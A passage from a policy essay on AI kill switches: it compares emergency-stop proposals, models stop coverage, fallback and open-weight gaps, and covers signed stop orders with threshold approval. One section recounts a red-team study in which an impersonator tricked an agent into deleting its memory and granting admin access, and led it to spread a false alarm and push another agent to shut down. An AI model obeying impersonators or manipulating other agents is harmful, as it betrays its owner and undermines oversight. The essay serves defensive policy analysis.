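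The duty would also be hard to meet at some sites. There is no working prototype of an off-switch built into an AI chip, so a law could not yet require one. But cloud companies can already shut down a customer's server, so an emergency power over them would mostly need new legal authority and a way to identify the right server.

### The proposals compared

| | H.R. 9917 | California's recommendations | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Perez |
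|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Large companies that offer expensive models to others | AI developers | Developers of large models and operators of computing clusters | Whoever controls a stop site, including infrastructure operators |
| Trigger for an order | One of four defined incidents | An emergency in which a company refuses to act | No emergency order | An emergency |
| Stop sites reached | The model and its servers | The model | The model and its servers, including some rented clusters | All six |
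| Time limit | None | For legislators to settle | Not applicable | Orders expire |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days | For legislators to settle | Ordinary lawsuits | Authorities and evaluators can obtain evidence |
| Conditions for resuming | None | For legislators to settle | None | Should form part of the law |

The last row matters because a long stop can itself cause harm. Perez finds that existing laws contain almost nothing on the kind of staged, evidence-based return that Anthropic's models made in June and July, and H.R. 9917 would do little to change that.

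### How each would work in the connector emergency

**H.R. 9917** could reach the 6,000 agents that use the two US vendors' models, but perhaps not in time. Because the agents are still pursuing their owners' goal of keeping bearings in stock and are hiding nothing, the only trigger that fits is $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct.

The bill seems to apply that figure to each AI system separately. If the two US vendors each serve 3,000 of the 10,000 agents and every agent causes $30,000 in damage, the total is $300 million. But each US vendor's system accounts for only $90 million, so the Secretary could not issue an order to either vendor. If each unwanted order causes a $10 loss and an agent places 20 a minute, each vendor's system would reach the threshold after nearly three hours. Counting the damage from all the systems involved in one emergency would solve this problem.

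The vendors could use their controls sooner without an order, so the duty to maintain those controls may be the more useful half of the bill. The bill does not exclude the foreign companies whose models run 2,500 of the agents, but an American agency may struggle to enforce an order against a vendor with no staff or assets in the United States. The bill would not reach the 1,500 agents that run open-weight models on their owners' machines.

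**California's proposed power** would also reach at most 6,000 agents, and only if the vendors refused to help. They would have little reason to refuse, since their own customers would want the orders to stop. The proposed requirement to demonstrate a working shutdown could still help, but shutting down a whole model would be far too broad here, so the state would also need to require controls over individual accounts.

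**The SAFE AI Act**, as outlined, would fit this case poorly because its emergency power concerns dangerous models, and the models here are working properly.

**S.B. 1047** would have left the decision to the vendors, who could have cut off the same 6,000 agents. Its rule for computing clusters would not have covered a purchasing agent, which uses far too little computing.

**Perez's scheme** would reach the most agents. Orders to the US model vendors and cloud companies could stop the 7,250 agents those firms can reach between them. The other 2,750 deployers would also have to maintain their own stop controls, but someone would still have to find and contact each of them.

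The connector's publisher may be able to fix the problem more precisely than anyone listed in the table, by sending a clean update. The publisher would have no duties under H.R. 9917 unless it also ran a large AI business. Under Perez's approach, the parties could name the publisher in their joint plan, because a connector is one of the points where someone can cut an agent off from its tools.

### Objections to the drafting

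Newsom's 2024 objection to size thresholds also applies to H.R. 9917. TechTarget expects the $500 million revenue test to limit the bill to major developers, which is largely what the bill's supporters intend. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter describes a duty on "the largest AI developers" to be able to contain their most powerful systems. The thresholds would exclude fewer agents than one might expect, since nearly all 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on three families of models. The Secretary could also change the definitions every year, but that would not help if an excluded system caused an emergency in the meantime.

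The omission of downloaded models is more serious. Lieu answered in August that "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the files to themselves, were already hacking other companies. Starting with the systems causing trouble now makes sense, especially since their providers can stop them. But the best open-weight models are only months behind, so this answer will become less convincing. To stop copies already on other people's computers, a law would have to apply to the people running them or the firms renting them servers.

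H.R. 9917's omission of infrastructure operators is its hardest gap to defend, because S.B. 1047 had already shown one way to include them. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out that decision. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this by requiring working controls in advance, but it would not help in their scenario of a hacking agent on rented machines. The original developer would probably have duties under the bill but has no control over the agent. The mid-sized firm running the agent could stop it but probably earns too little to have duties. The data centre could shut down the machines, but the bill would not allow the Secretary to order it to.

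Critics also disagree with how the proposals define an emergency. Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" leave officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. H.R. 9917 is more specific, but its loss-of-control trigger is very broad. Read literally, it could cover an agent that misunderstands an instruction and reorganises the wrong folder. The requirement that an order be proportionate should prevent a shutdown over such a minor error, but a company that thought the Secretary had overreacted would have to comply before disputing the order.

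Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement reported by Nextgov that advanced models should never enter use "without a reliable off switch". Another supporter of the controls, quoted by Lieu's office, argues that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. If so, customers need not wait for Congress to require the controls. TechTarget advises companies to consider asking for them now in their contracts with AI vendors. That would let the pump company obtain a way to suspend its own agent, even from a vendor too small for the bill to cover.

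## Who should hold the power to order a stop?

H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop, and California's recommendations would let the state do so. For now, the decision mostly belongs to the companies that run the models and the servers. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, anyone giving the order would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. In the connector emergency, none of the candidates would know all of this.

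### Six candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Reach | Conflict of interest | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor | Good on its own models, poor on what customers wanted | Minutes | Its own customers | Loses revenue by stopping | Cutting off a competitor or critic |
| Deployers | Best on whether the agent is doing its job | Minutes, once they notice | Their own agents | Want the work finished | Little |
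| Infrastructure operators | Poor | Minutes | Whatever runs on their machines | Lose revenue, and some sell rival models | Same as vendors |
| One government agency | Depends on reports from companies | Hours, if it has the power and the staff | Companies within the country | Political more than commercial | Punishing a disfavoured company |
| Courts | What the parties can prove | Hours at best, often weeks | The parties to the case | Least | Difficult, because judges give reasons |
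| A body shared by firms or states | Its members' combined evidence | Depends on how many must agree | Its members' combined reach | Members may be rivals | Collusion, or blocking a justified stop |

The pump company can judge its agent's work by counting the bearings it receives, but it is badly placed to judge harm the agent does to others. If the agent broke into other companies' systems to find cheaper stock, the bearings would still arrive, and the pump company might be the last to hear about the break-ins.

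Vendors can act quickly but have reasons not to. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position. Colgan and colleagues say legal worries may also hold a developer back. A vendor may also know less about its own models than it thinks. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

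A government agency would know even less. CNAS (2025) describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. An American agency would also face a constitutional obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) classify restricting access to a hosted model as a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it takes place, which American courts rarely allow. They add that Congress must authorize the agency to act. An order to stop one agent's purchases would probably be easier to defend than an order against a whole model, because buying bearings is conduct more than speech.

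Courts are better placed to review a stop than to issue the initial order. A body shared by the vendors and cloud companies could combine their reach, but a vendor gains customers when a competitor's service goes down, so its vote to stop a competitor's agents is hard to trust.

### The case for a public power

A vendor that leaves a dangerous agent running bears only part of the damage. In July, Hugging Face had to rebuild its own machines and had no way to make OpenAI stop anything. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, recounts that the agents roamed the internet for four days, targeted another AI company's customer and used exposed logins to get into at least four public services. It argues that this would be a felony if a human did it. Lieu is promoting his own bill, but the point about outsiders holds regardless of the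 bill's merits. A vendor's contract gives the people an agent harms no say, so somebody should be able to act for them.

Competition strengthens the case for letting someone other than the vendors order a stop. If one US vendor suspended its 3,000 faulty purchasing agents while the other waited, the careful vendor's customers would suffer the disruption first and might switch. An order to both vendors at once would remove that disadvantage. Mike Litvinenko, who runs the company Eximion, told TechRound in *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that AI companies need their own emergency stop but that he would not leave the legal power with them alone.

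A national power to order a stop is less useful to a country that hosts few of the systems. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The warning in that title is a fair objection to relying on a British switch, which would do little about systems running in the United States, but it is a much weaker objection to an American one.

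### Two arguments from Lawfare

Two articles on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, examine what a public power to order a stop would need. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite polling, conducted after the summer's incidents, which found that six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity and that half wanted development paused. Such widespread worry explains the demand for a switch but doesn't settle any of these questions. H.R. 9917 names an official to give the order. Its standard for when a shutdown is justified is weaker, because its loss-of-control trigger could cover a trivial error.

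Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, examined the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic received it. He thinks the Commerce Department most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Before the June order, no one had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

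He finds the legal basis plausible, but how far it stretches depends on what the department was controlling:

- **The model's weights**, the numbers that make up the model, fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so this control would affect the company's foreign employees and no ordinary users.
- **Dangerous outputs**, such as help with a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled technology.
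- **All foreign use** is the hardest to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software hosted in the United States. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

The facts were just as contested. Anthropic described a narrow bypass, but David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the company had refused to fix a grave flaw or withdraw the model. Amazon, which reportedly raised the alarm, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had money to lose by speaking up. That suggests its concern was sincere, but it doesn't support the government's remedy.

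Rozenshtein mainly objects that the letter applied no verifiable standard. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. If the government wants the power to switch frontier models on and off, Rozenshtein concludes, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that any such power include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

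This supports setting the power out properly in writing, but it doesn't settle who should hold it. The administration also persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that month, which weakens the suspicion that it was singling out Anthropic. But without a published standard, neither company could show that it had been treated the same as the other.

### Political misuse and wrongful stops

The worry about political misuse has a basis in this year's events. Before the June order, the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that this was probably illegal retaliation for the company's speech, according to a TechRound contributor. An official with the power to order a stop could also misuse it by doing nothing while a favoured company's agents caused harm, and that inaction would be harder to challenge in court.

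A useful safeguard would require the agency to explain, within days, why the same order does not apply to comparable models. In June, that rule would have forced the government to answer Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. Some of the evidence might have to stay secret, but a judge could read it in private.

An honest mistake in ordering a stop can also do a lot of harm. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a stop could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

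The connector emergency shows how much the breadth of a stop matters. Suppose again that each unwanted order costs $10, so a faulty agent costs its owner $12,000 an hour. Suppose also that a company without its agent spends an extra $500 an hour on buying by hand. Suspending one account is then worthwhile if the chance that its agent is faulty is above 500 ÷ 12,000, or about 4%. A phone call from a supplier would be enough evidence to put the chance well above 4%.

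Shutting down both US vendors' models would save the 6,000 affected companies $72 million an hour. But if each of the vendors' two million customers lost $500 an hour, the shutdown would cost $1 billion an hour, so it would be a mistake even if everyone were certain about the fault.

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory kill switch is itself a danger. In 1993, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised parties exploit that access. The piece says a kill switch would build the same sort of deliberate weakness into systems that banks, power grids and water companies will depend on. It adds that foreign governments may avoid American agents that an American company must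 be able to turn off. The worldwide loss of Fable 5 in June makes that fear reasonable.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker. As CyberScoop concedes, the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Vendors can already suspend accounts, and H.R. 9917 would leave the controls with them. The bill would add a new way to trigger those controls, a government order, which someone could forge.

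### Checking that a stop order is genuine

Anyone who can forge a stop order can shut down somebody else's business. A vendor's system could guard against this as follows:

1. The authority writes an order that names the accounts, the action, the time of issue, the expiry time and a serial number that it will never use again.
2. It signs the order with its private key.
3. The vendor's system checks the signature against a public key that it stored in advance. A key that arrives with the order proves nothing, because a forger can enclose his own.
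4. The system checks what the key's holder may order. A key might be good for suspending accounts but not for deleting data.
5. It rejects an expired order or a repeated serial number, so nobody can reuse last month's genuine order.
6. It carries out the order, logs it and returns a signed receipt.

A forged order to resume could restart a dangerous agent, so orders to resume need the same checks as orders to stop. Ordinary software should do the checking, because persuasive text can't change the result of a signature check, whereas it could sway a language model.

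In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. When a stranger repeatedly asked Ash for private information about other users, Ash refused and referred him to Chris.

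The stranger then changed his display name to "Chris". Ash still refused, because Discord gives each account a permanent number and his had not changed. So the stranger opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there, and it accepted him as its owner. It complied with his request to shut down the system. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and conversation records, changed its own name and gave him administrative access.

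Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded, so the case shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, but this protects only against impostors on Discord. They conclude more broadly that any agent that relies on how people present themselves, without cryptographic or similar proof, remains vulnerable to an attacker who starts a new conversation.

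The same agent, Ash, also fell for an invented emergency. A researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a named man was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list within minutes. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared rulebook, then added a "holiday" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. A fake stop order can spread from agent to agent if each obeys any message that sounds urgent and official.

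Calling back to confirm is still sensible, but it offers less protection than it used to. The 2025 survey *Security of Internet of Agents* describes attackers who use AI-generated content to imitate an agent's owner, including audio that sounds like noise to people but that agents recognise as the owner's voice.

If chips need regular permission to run, such as the message every minute that Nitzberg suggested to Hall, an attacker can't forge a stop order because there isn't one. But the attacker could stop the chips by blocking the messages, which requires no key.

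### Any three of five

If one official holds the key that signs stop orders, anyone who steals the key or blackmails that official can issue a false order. Requiring approval from any *k* of *n* holders, where *k* is more than one but less than *n*, makes a false order harder to issue and still allows a real one when one holder is absent.

In the simplest method, each holder has a separate key, and the vendor's system counts valid signatures. Secret sharing instead splits one key into pieces. A scheme that requires three of five holders can use a curve of the form *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *s* is the secret. If the curve is 7 + 2*x* + *x*², the five holders receive its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine such a curve, so any three holders can recover the 7. The first three calculate it as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22. Two holders learn nothing about the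 secret, because a curve through their two points could have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems do the same arithmetic with enormous numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Separate keys seem better for a stop order, because they leave a record of who approved it and nobody has to assemble the whole key on one machine.

Suppose each of five holders is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. There are 10 ways to choose three holders from five and 5 ways to choose four, so the chance of reaching at least three is:

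10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ = 0.07290 + 0.32805 + 0.59049 ≈ 0.991

Now suppose an attacker has compromised each holder with probability 0.05. The chance that the attacker controls at least three is:

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

| Approvals needed | Enough holders are reachable | A false order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
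| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five holders to approve a stop beats relying on a single holder on both counts, but the 99.1% chance of reaching three holders depends on the deadline. If each holder has only a 50% chance of answering within five minutes, the chance of reaching at least three in that time falls to 50%. Holders can also disagree. Even with the availability that gives the 99.1% figure, if each holder who answers approves a justified stop 80% of the time, the order goes through about 86% of the time.

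Both calculations are wrong if the holders are not independent. Suppose three of the five work for one company and log in through the same system. If an intruder takes over that system with probability 0.05, the intruder gets the three approvals needed, and a false order succeeds 5% of the time instead of 0.12%. If an outage cuts off all three 10% of the time, no stop is possible during the outage, because the other two holders are not enough. Both failure rates are then the same as with a single holder.

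It is easy to spot holders who share an employer, but harder to notice when they all rely on the same evidence. Five honest holders who read the same forged log may all approve a wrongful stop. A government that can compel three of the holders can also order a stop by itself. Choosing holders from different organisations and countries helps against government pressure, but not against a forged log unless at least one holder has another source of information.

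### The keys to the internet's root

A scheme like this has protected part of the internet since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect falsified answers. The signatures form a chain leading up to a single key for the root of the system. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates this key.

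IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that contains the key, and enough of them must stay while it is active. A separate group holds seven shares of a recovery key, and rebuilding that key takes five. With the same probabilities as before, at least three of seven people would be available 99.98% of the time and corrupt 0.38% of the time, while at least five of seven would be available 97.4% of the time and corrupt 0.0006% of the time. The policy thus sets a higher threshold for rebuilding the system's most sensitive secret than for routine use.

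Each of the two sites has its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from thirteen countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, a company that also helps run the root. Each officer's credentials are kept in a deposit box that opens only with both a staff key and the officer's own key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). The policy prints the PIN for all the officers' smartcards, 11223344, so the security comes from who holds the boxes and who is watching.

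The arrangement ran into trouble in 2020. In February, a faulty safe mechanism postponed a signing ceremony (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020), but the work was not urgent and the delay did no harm. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, 2020). In a slide presentation, IANA (2020) asked whether staff should drill open the officers' deposit boxes, as they had done twice before when officers resigned, and called the worldwide spread of holders, which protects against collusion, "basically your worst enemy" in such a recovery. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders present would destroy confidence in the model.

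ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) describes the compromise. The officers' credentials went to several ICANN staff members near Los Angeles. Seven people performed the ceremony on site while the officers took part remotely and the public could watch online. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. For that one ceremony, ICANN employees held the credentials of people chosen for their independence from ICANN, but the ceremony's openness partly made up for this.

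Root signing is a limited precedent for stop orders because a stop is much more urgent. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, there are usually four ceremonies a year, and the policy requires the operator to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice. The bearings agent could place 864,000 orders in those 30 days. If a ceremony is late, earlier signatures keep working for weeks or months, but every minute's delay in a stop adds to the damage.

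The officers' task is also easier than a stop-key holder's would be. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a key holder describes checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags to confirm that everyone follows the procedure. The officers don't have to decide whether the root should be signed. Holders of a stop key would have to weigh disputed evidence about a company's product, perhaps at night and with the company's lawyers on the call. Computers around the world already recognise the root key, but there is no stop key that every AI vendor and cloud company has agreed to honour.

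### A different holder for each kind of stop

The root-key policy is a reason to require more approvals when an error would do more harm. The vendor, the deployer or the cloud company should be able to suspend a single account without anyone else's approval, since a 4% chance of a real problem can justify doing so. Legislators could encourage this by protecting a company from lawsuits if it acted reasonably and restored the account promptly after a mistake.

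If a company refuses to act, a public agency should be able to order a stop limited to the agents causing harm. The agency should publish its reasons. Courts are too slow to decide first, so a judge should review the order soon afterwards.

Stopping a whole model, or agents from many vendors at once, should need approval from three of five parties. These might be the agency, a court-appointed technical expert, an infrastructure operator, a vendor whose models are not involved, and a customer representative. The vendor under suspicion would supply evidence but have no vote. The uninvolved vendor may want to hurt a competitor, but it would need two other parties to agree.

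People would push for an exception for times when three holders can't be found. The drilled deposit boxes show why that is both tempting and risky. If one official could order the same stop alone whenever the others failed to answer, an attacker would need only that official's key and a way to keep the others from answering.

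## What happens when only some agents answer to the order?

Even a genuine, properly approved stop order can miss most of the agents doing the damage. Coverage is the share of the agents involved in an emergency that a given authority can stop. In the connector emergency, a US order to the two American vendors reaches 6,000 of the 10,000 agents. Coverage is still below 60%, because some of those agents will switch to another model and carry on.

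### Should an authority act faster or reach further?

Suppose 30% of the 6,000 agents have a fallback to a model outside the order. Then 4,200 stop and 1,800 resume, which brings the total still running to 5,800. Coverage is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 42%. Switching models doesn't fix the fault, because the connector reports the same empty shelves to any model. The 5,800 agents still running place almost 7 million orders an hour.

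Suppose also that the order takes effect four hours into the emergency. The authority could improve on this in two ways:

- **A faster order** goes to the same two vendors but takes effect after two hours.
- **A wider order** still takes four hours but also goes to the US cloud companies, which shut down agent programs on their servers.

If half of the programs that use foreign or fallback models run on US clouds, the wider order stops another 1,250 agents with foreign models and 900 of the 1,800 that switched to a fallback model. A fallback model can't keep these agents running, because the program that does the switching has itself been shut down.

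A halt order that stops *S* agents after *t* hours, in an emergency that lasts *T* hours, prevents *S* × (*T* − *t*) agent-hours of faulty ordering. Each agent places 1,200 orders an hour. In a 24-hour emergency, the faster halt order, which stops 4,200 agents after two hours, prevents 4,200 × 22 = 92,400 agent-hours. The wider one, which stops 6,350 agents after four hours, prevents 6,350 × 20 = 127,000. But if the connector's publisher ends the emergency after six hours by sending out a clean update, the faster halt order prevents 16,800 agent-hours and the wider one only 12,700.

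| Share with a fallback | Agents the vendors stop | Agents still running | Extra agents the clouds stop | The wider order is better if the emergency lasts more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,250 | 13.6 hours |
| 10% | 5,400 | 4,600 | 1,550 | 11.0 hours |
| 30% | 4,200 | 5,800 | 2,150 | 7.9 hours |
| 50% | 3,000 | 7,000 | 2,750 | 6.2 hours |
| 70% | 1,800 | 8,200 | 3,350 | 5.1 hours |

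As fallback becomes more common, getting vendors to act faster achieves less, and it becomes worth taking the time to find the cloud accounts. Off-switches in chips might one day widen coverage further, but nobody has built a working one.

Some fallbacks would lead from one US vendor to the other, though the table assumes that they all lead outside the order. In a survey of large companies' technology chiefs by the investment firm a16z, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). If both figures describe the same companies, at least 22% used both. An order that gives each vendor a list of only its own faulty accounts would miss an agent that moves to its owner's account at the other vendor. Giving both vendors the full list of affected companies would prevent this.

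### How common is fallback?

The 30% is a guess. Surveys count companies that use several models, which is much easier than counting agents that would change vendors automatically.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses 2026 data from more than a thousand customers of the company, which makes monitoring software. Over 70% of them used three or more models, but those models could all come from one vendor, and a company might use each for a different job. Datadog's customers also rely on cloud services more than most companies do.

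*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 59% of the agents combined several models. The interviewed teams did so to save money, to handle speech or specialised data, or to keep an old model running because a newer one broke their agent. These motives give little reason to assume that one model could take over if another were halted. An agent that needs one model to read documents and another to choose a supplier may even be easier to stop, because losing either model halts it.

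The teams' trouble with upgrades also suggests that an untested fallback may fail. But Staufer and colleagues found that agents sold to businesses typically work with models from different providers, so their makers have already done some of the work needed to switch models.

Companies can switch between model providers reliably if they set it up properly. Gateways such as LiteLLM and OpenRouter sit between the agent program and several providers, and resend a failed request to another provider. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 provider failures during conversations. The replacement model could use earlier details 99.2% of the time when the study's gateway passed it the whole conversation, but almost never when the gateway passed only the latest message.

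Pandey and Singh, who work for Metriqual, a maker of this kind of gateway, present the near-zero result as typical of existing products. That seems too harsh. They themselves say that LiteLLM forwards the identical request, and a request in the usual format already contains the whole conversation. An agent behind an ordinary gateway could therefore probably continue the job from where it was after a vendor cut it off.

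The simulated failures were timeouts, server errors and rate limits, which are caps on how many requests a customer may send. A suspended account may produce a different error, which could help the authority because some gateways may not be set to switch in response. Vendors and gateway makers could also agree on a special refusal for emergency stops, which gateways would be set not to route around.

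Banning fallback altogether would be a mistake. Datadog counted nearly 8.4 million rate-limit errors in March 2026, so a company whose agents do important work has good reason to keep a second provider. That provider may also become overloaded. In a test with 100 simultaneous conversations, Pandey and Singh found that programs retrying at fixed intervals kept hitting the fallback provider's rate limit until the whole system failed. Longer, randomly varied intervals solved this. An overloaded fallback provider might therefore stop some of the 1,800 agents by accident, along with healthy agents at the same company that share the rate limit.

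### Open-weight models have no vendor to call

Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models and three used open ones. Those three chose open models either because a hosted model would have cost too much for their workload or because rules barred them from sharing sensitive data. Three out of 20 is 15%, the same share as in the connector emergency, but the true share could easily be very different because the sample is so small. The interviews date from 2025, and the researchers found their first participants through their own contacts at large technology companies.

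In the connector emergency, each of the 1,500 companies running an open-weight model can stop its own agent, but telling them all to do so takes time. Twenty people making 15-minute calls would need almost 19 hours to reach every company. The average agent would keep ordering for more than nine hours before its company got the call, and together the agents would place nearly 17 million orders. This assumes that the callers have a complete list with working phone numbers, which the suppliers' customer records might provide but no AI vendor could.

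An order to vendors can also increase the number of agents outside its reach. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during the July attack, after commercial models refused to analyse its logs. A company with suitable chips could do the same after losing its hosted model. If its agent was faulty, the authority would then have to contact that company too, and no vendor could help.

### Loose ends between stopped and running agents

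The figure of 4,200 stopped agents may overstate the order's effect if some of them had sub-agents. Suppose the purchasing agent has told a sub-agent on a foreign model to buy bearings wherever they are cheapest until told to stop. The order stops the purchasing agent, which can then no longer check the sub-agent's results or tell it to stop buying. The sub-agent can keep spending with its own credential.

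This problem probably affects only a minority of agents for now. Datadog found that 59% of requests to agent applications led to only one service call, and 18% led to three or more. It takes this as evidence that most agents are still single units. A service call is a rough stand-in for a sub-agent, but if 18% of the 4,200 stopped agents each had one sub-agent running outside the order, 756 sub-agents would be left without a parent agent. Developers could limit the damage by making each sub-agent shut down if it loses contact with its parent.

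Stopping an agent can also leave transactions half-finished. Perez notes that a clean stop has to close each thing the agent has left pending. Suppose the pump company's agent is switching suppliers, and the vendor cuts it off after it has cancelled the old contract but before it has signed the new one. The company now has no supplier, which is worse than if the agent had never started or had been allowed to finish.

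A partial stop causes a problem that a full stop would avoid, because the agent on the other side of a deal may still be running. If a pump company's purchasing agent is halted after ordering bearings, the supplier's sales agent might still ship them and send an invoice, as the contract allows. If nobody at the pump company is watching the purchasing agent's inbox, the invoice goes unanswered and the sales agent might add the late fee set out in the contract.

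According to Perez, when a federal court halts a dangerous operation, American workplace law requires the shutdown to take place "in a safe and orderly manner". A similar rule for agents might give a stopped agent a few minutes to cancel open orders but forbid it to place new ones. That rule would suit the pump company's case better than the case of an agent under an attacker's control.

### Stopping the defenders

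Defenders are likely to use agents that a shutdown order can stop, because they have registered accounts with well-known vendors and usually obey the law. An attacker can choose a model the order doesn't cover. According to OpenAI's account of the July attack, quoted by Perez, Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped the intrusion. A general shutdown of hosted models that week might have disabled some of those agents. OpenAI's own agents, which ran on internal servers, would have continued unless the order also covered research systems.

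The June directive had a milder version of this fault. Organisations that had built their defensive work around Mythos 5 had to change tools at short notice, while attackers could find comparable abilities in other models. Defenders use those abilities every day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

A partial shutdown can make an emergency worse if it also stops the agents that were limiting the damage. Suppose purchasing agents place 12 million false orders an hour and the bearing suppliers' screening agents reject 60% of them, so 4.8 million get through. The authority then shuts down both US vendors' models completely. This stops 42% of the purchasing agents, and the rest place about 7 million false orders an hour. But the screening agents ran on the same models, so they stop too. Nearly all of the 7 million orders now get through,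 about 45% more than before the shutdown.

In this example, a stop that removes all the defenders increases the damage if they were blocking a larger share of it than the order covers. Suspending only the faulty purchasing agents' accounts avoids this problem, as long as no company uses the same account for screening and purchasing.

### Why firms may move out of reach

A vendor that obeys an order risks losing customers to one that doesn't have to. Companies add new vendors readily. Among Datadog's customers, the share using Google's models rose by 20 percentage points in a year, and the share using Anthropic's rose by 23. A foreign vendor could advertise that no American order can interrupt its service.

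*US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that after the June order, European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that arbitrary US rules could cut off their projects. Their alarm is evidence that some customers had a reason to leave, but it doesn't show how many did.

Even modest changes would weaken the next order. Suppose that after the connector emergency, 10% of the 6,000 companies move to foreign or open-weight models, and the share of the rest with a fallback rises from 30% to 50%. A second order would stop 5,400 × 0.5 = 2,700 agents. Coverage would fall from 42% to 27% without any change in the law.

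Customers' reactions probably depend on whom the order hurts. The pump company wants its faulty agent stopped, so it has little reason to leave a vendor that complies. A hospital has a very good reason to leave if it loses a healthy scheduling agent because of a fault in another company's agent. Narrow orders are therefore better for future coverage as well as for the current emergency.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

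Stock markets have already had an emergency in which automated systems interacted across many venues and each venue could halt only its own trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated together.

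Their final report, dated 30 September 2010 according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, starts with a large automated sale of E-mini futures. These are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The selling program based its pace on trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as others traded more.

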